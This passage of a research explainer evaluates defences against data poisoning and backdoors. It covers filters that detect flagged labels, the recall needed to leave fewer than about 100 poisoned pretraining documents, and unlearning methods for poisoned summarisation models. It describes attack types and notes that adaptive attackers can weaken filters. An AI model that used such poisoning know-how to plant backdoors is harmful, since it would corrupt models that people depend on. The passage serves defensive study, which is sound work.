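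SPECTRE removes more clean pictures because it has to search every class. When Dey and Islam gave it the attacker's target class, it caught 83% of the wrong dog-to-cat labels and removed 1,739 clean pictures. The prototype test caught 90% and removed 2,082, so the two were about equally efficient there.

Dey and Islam also helped the prototype test by setting the number of pictures it deleted to the number the neighbour test had flagged, so they didn't check whether it could produce a sensible number on its own. The prototype test does need less computation than SPECTRE, which requires training a model on the poisoned data before filtering and so doubles the number of training runs. Calculating the DINOv2 features and scores added about 8% to the computation for one run.

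Neither filter removed the dog-to-cat attack. Dogs resemble cats far more than trucks resemble deer, so the wrong labels are harder to spot. In DINOv2's features, 265 dogs had cats as at least half of their nearest neighbours, while no truck had that large a share of deer. The prototype test also left an attack success rate of about 24% on two other pairs of similar classes, car to truck and cat to dog.

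### A higher AUROC and a worse model

Dey and Islam also ran Confident Learning, an established method that uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to find label errors. They ran it on the same DINOv2 features and used it to delete the same number of pictures, 2,728, in the dog-to-cat attack.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 0.35 | 67.3% |
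| Prototype test | 0.951 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

A defender choosing by AUROC would pick Confident Learning and leave 2.6 times as much of the attack. Confident Learning ranked the whole dataset slightly better, but it did much worse in the top 5.5% of the ranking, which is the only part that deletion affects. On car to truck, it again had a higher AUROC and a lower AUPRC.

The prototype test had the higher AUPRC on all four pairs, but AUPRC isn't a perfect guide either. On dog to cat, a variant of the neighbour test that used degrees of similarity had a higher AUPRC than the original (0.42 compared with 0.35) but left a slightly higher attack success rate (56.9% compared with 53.6%). Seed noise could explain a difference that small, but the variant also did slightly worse on truck to deer.

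### How many poisoned examples can remain

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, the recall a filter needs depends on how many the attacker planted. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents worked and 100 failed. Suppose a defender wants to leave no more than 100 of m poisoned documents. The filter then needs

recall ≥ 1 − 100/m

| Poisoned documents | Documents to catch | Recall needed |
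|---|---|---|
| 250 | 150 | 60% |
| 500 | 400 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 99% |

A filter with 80% recall would therefore stop an attack that uses 250 poisoned documents, because only 50 would remain. If the attack used 1,000, 200 would remain, which might be enough for it to succeed. The defender usually doesn't know the number of poisoned documents, m, so no fixed recall guarantees safety. The required recall could also be lower than the table suggests, because the attack's threshold is somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. If 200 were also too few, catching 50 of 250 would stop the attack.

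A larger corpus doesn't raise the limit of 100, because it is a number of documents and not a share of the data.

Dey and Islam's results broadly fit the idea that the number left matters. The table uses their published recall figures to estimate how many wrong labels remained. It shows the prototype test without trimming. The counts for that test are ranges because the published figures are for slightly smaller and larger deletions.

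| Attack | Filter | Wrong labels left | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 1,500 | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | Neighbour test | About 130 | 8.6% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | About 55 | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Prototype test | 10 to 23 | 0.4% |
| Dog to cat | None | 1,500 | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | Neighbour test | About 485 | 53.6% |
| Dog to cat | Prototype test | 117 to 384 | 23.0% |

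Both attacks succeeded less often when fewer wrong labels remained. But the filters also deleted different pictures, so the number of wrong labels may not be the only cause.

The recall formula also assumes that poisoned examples are interchangeable. This wasn't true of the Witches' Brew attack on CIFAR-10, where fewer than a fifth of the poisoned examples mattered. The formula should work better for the gibberish documents, which all follow one template.

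Dey and Islam also report a result that seems to contradict the formula. Both they and *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* found that an attacker who knows how a filter works can weaken it. Against such an attacker in dog-to-cat runs, the prototype test caught 28.4% of the wrong labels and the neighbour test caught 45.0%, with each deleting 5% of the data. After retraining, the attack success rates were 24.2% and 22.2% respectively, too close to tell apart with three seeds. Both rates were 4 to 5 percentage points lower than with no deletion. Dey and Islam conclude that beyond some point, catching more poison stops reducing the attack's success rate.

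That conclusion needs more evidence, because both filters left more than half of the wrong labels in place. If an attack works only above a certain number of poisoned examples, raising recall from 28% to 45% may achieve little when the number left is still well above that threshold, but raising it to 95% could still stop the attack.

The attack may still have been weakening. A model trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of dogs with the trigger as cats, so only about 18 points of the 24.2% came from the attack. If those points had fallen in proportion to the number of wrong labels left, the neighbour test would have brought the rate down to about 20%. The measured rate was 22.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points across three seeds, so we can't clearly tell a plateau from a steady decline.

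### Unlearning instead of retraining

Retraining a large model each time someone finds poisoned examples takes a lot of compute. Unlearning instead changes the trained model so that it behaves more as if it had never seen the flagged examples.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* combines this with an influence filter for summarisation models. The attacks used no trigger, and changed the training summaries to reverse the sentiment of the source, add toxic language, alter facts or portray social groups unfairly. The experiments covered nine models and six datasets, with up to 30,000 fine-tuning examples.

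When 10% of the examples were poisoned, the 20% with the highest influence contained 71% to 86% of the poison, depending on the model and attack. Checks for the four kinds of manipulation then narrowed the list, with a reported precision of 86% to 96% and recall of 84% to 94%. In most cases, this recall is higher than the share of the poison in the top 20%, which is impossible if recall was measured over the whole dataset. It may have been measured only over the poison that reached the checks, in which case overall recall was about 60% to 80%.

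The unlearning method is gradient ascent, which takes small steps that increase the loss on the flagged examples. It stops early if summary quality falls too far. The table compares it with other ways of repairing the model, with results averaged over all models and datasets. Recovery is the share of test cases in which the bad behaviour disappeared. ROUGE-1 measures the word overlap between a summary and a reference summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

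| Method | Recovery | Change in ROUGE-1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the flagged examples | 100% | 0 | 18 minutes |
| Gradient ascent | 85.3% | −0.004 | 14 minutes |
| Retraining only the affected parts of a divided dataset | 76.1% | −0.010 | 22 minutes |
| Pruning neurons that respond to the poison | 70.0% | −0.017 | 8 minutes |

Gradient ascent was the best alternative to retraining. It was four minutes faster and barely affected summary quality, but it left about 15% of the bad behaviour. Both approaches also need the influence scores, which took another 14 minutes to compute. These times don't support the paper's claim that its method is four to six times more efficient than retraining. The saving could be larger for big models, where retraining took several hours and unlearning took about 8 minutes, not counting the time to compute the influence scores.

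The 100% for retraining may also be too optimistic. The paper treats it as an upper limit, but a real filter misses some poison, and the retrained model would learn from it again. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about unlearning poison in general. Retraining without the identified data gives the ideal result when someone asks a company to delete their data, but not when the defender has found only some of the poison.

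False alarms affect the choice between deletion and unlearning. In the *Δ-Influence* experiments, where most of the flagged pictures were clean, Li and colleagues compared five ways of removing their effect:

- **Retraining from scratch** removed the attacks with little loss of accuracy.
- **Continuing to train the existing model on the remaining data** worked about as well and took less computation.
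- **SCRUB**, which uses gradient ascent, removed the attacks but made the model less accurate.
- **SSD**, which weakens the parameters most important to the flagged pictures, had the same problem.
- **BadT**, which trains the model to imitate a deliberately bad one on the flagged pictures, failed to remove the attacks.

Leaving a clean picture out of training because it was flagged by mistake does little harm, but gradient ascent pushes the model to do worse on it. Gradient ascent is therefore much better suited to the summarisation filter, where about nine in ten flagged examples were poisoned, than to a filter on a huge corpus. False alarms in a huge corpus could outnumber the poison by hundreds to one, and unlearning them all could damage much of what the model had learned from clean text.

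A defender who has only the trained model can't delete training examples. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) instead use a small set of new examples with the suspected kind of corruption to estimate how it changed the model's parameters, then subtract that change. They report that this nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy and recovered much of the performance lost to wrong labels. But the defender has to know what kind of corruption to imitate, which is difficult when nobody has found the backdoor's trigger.
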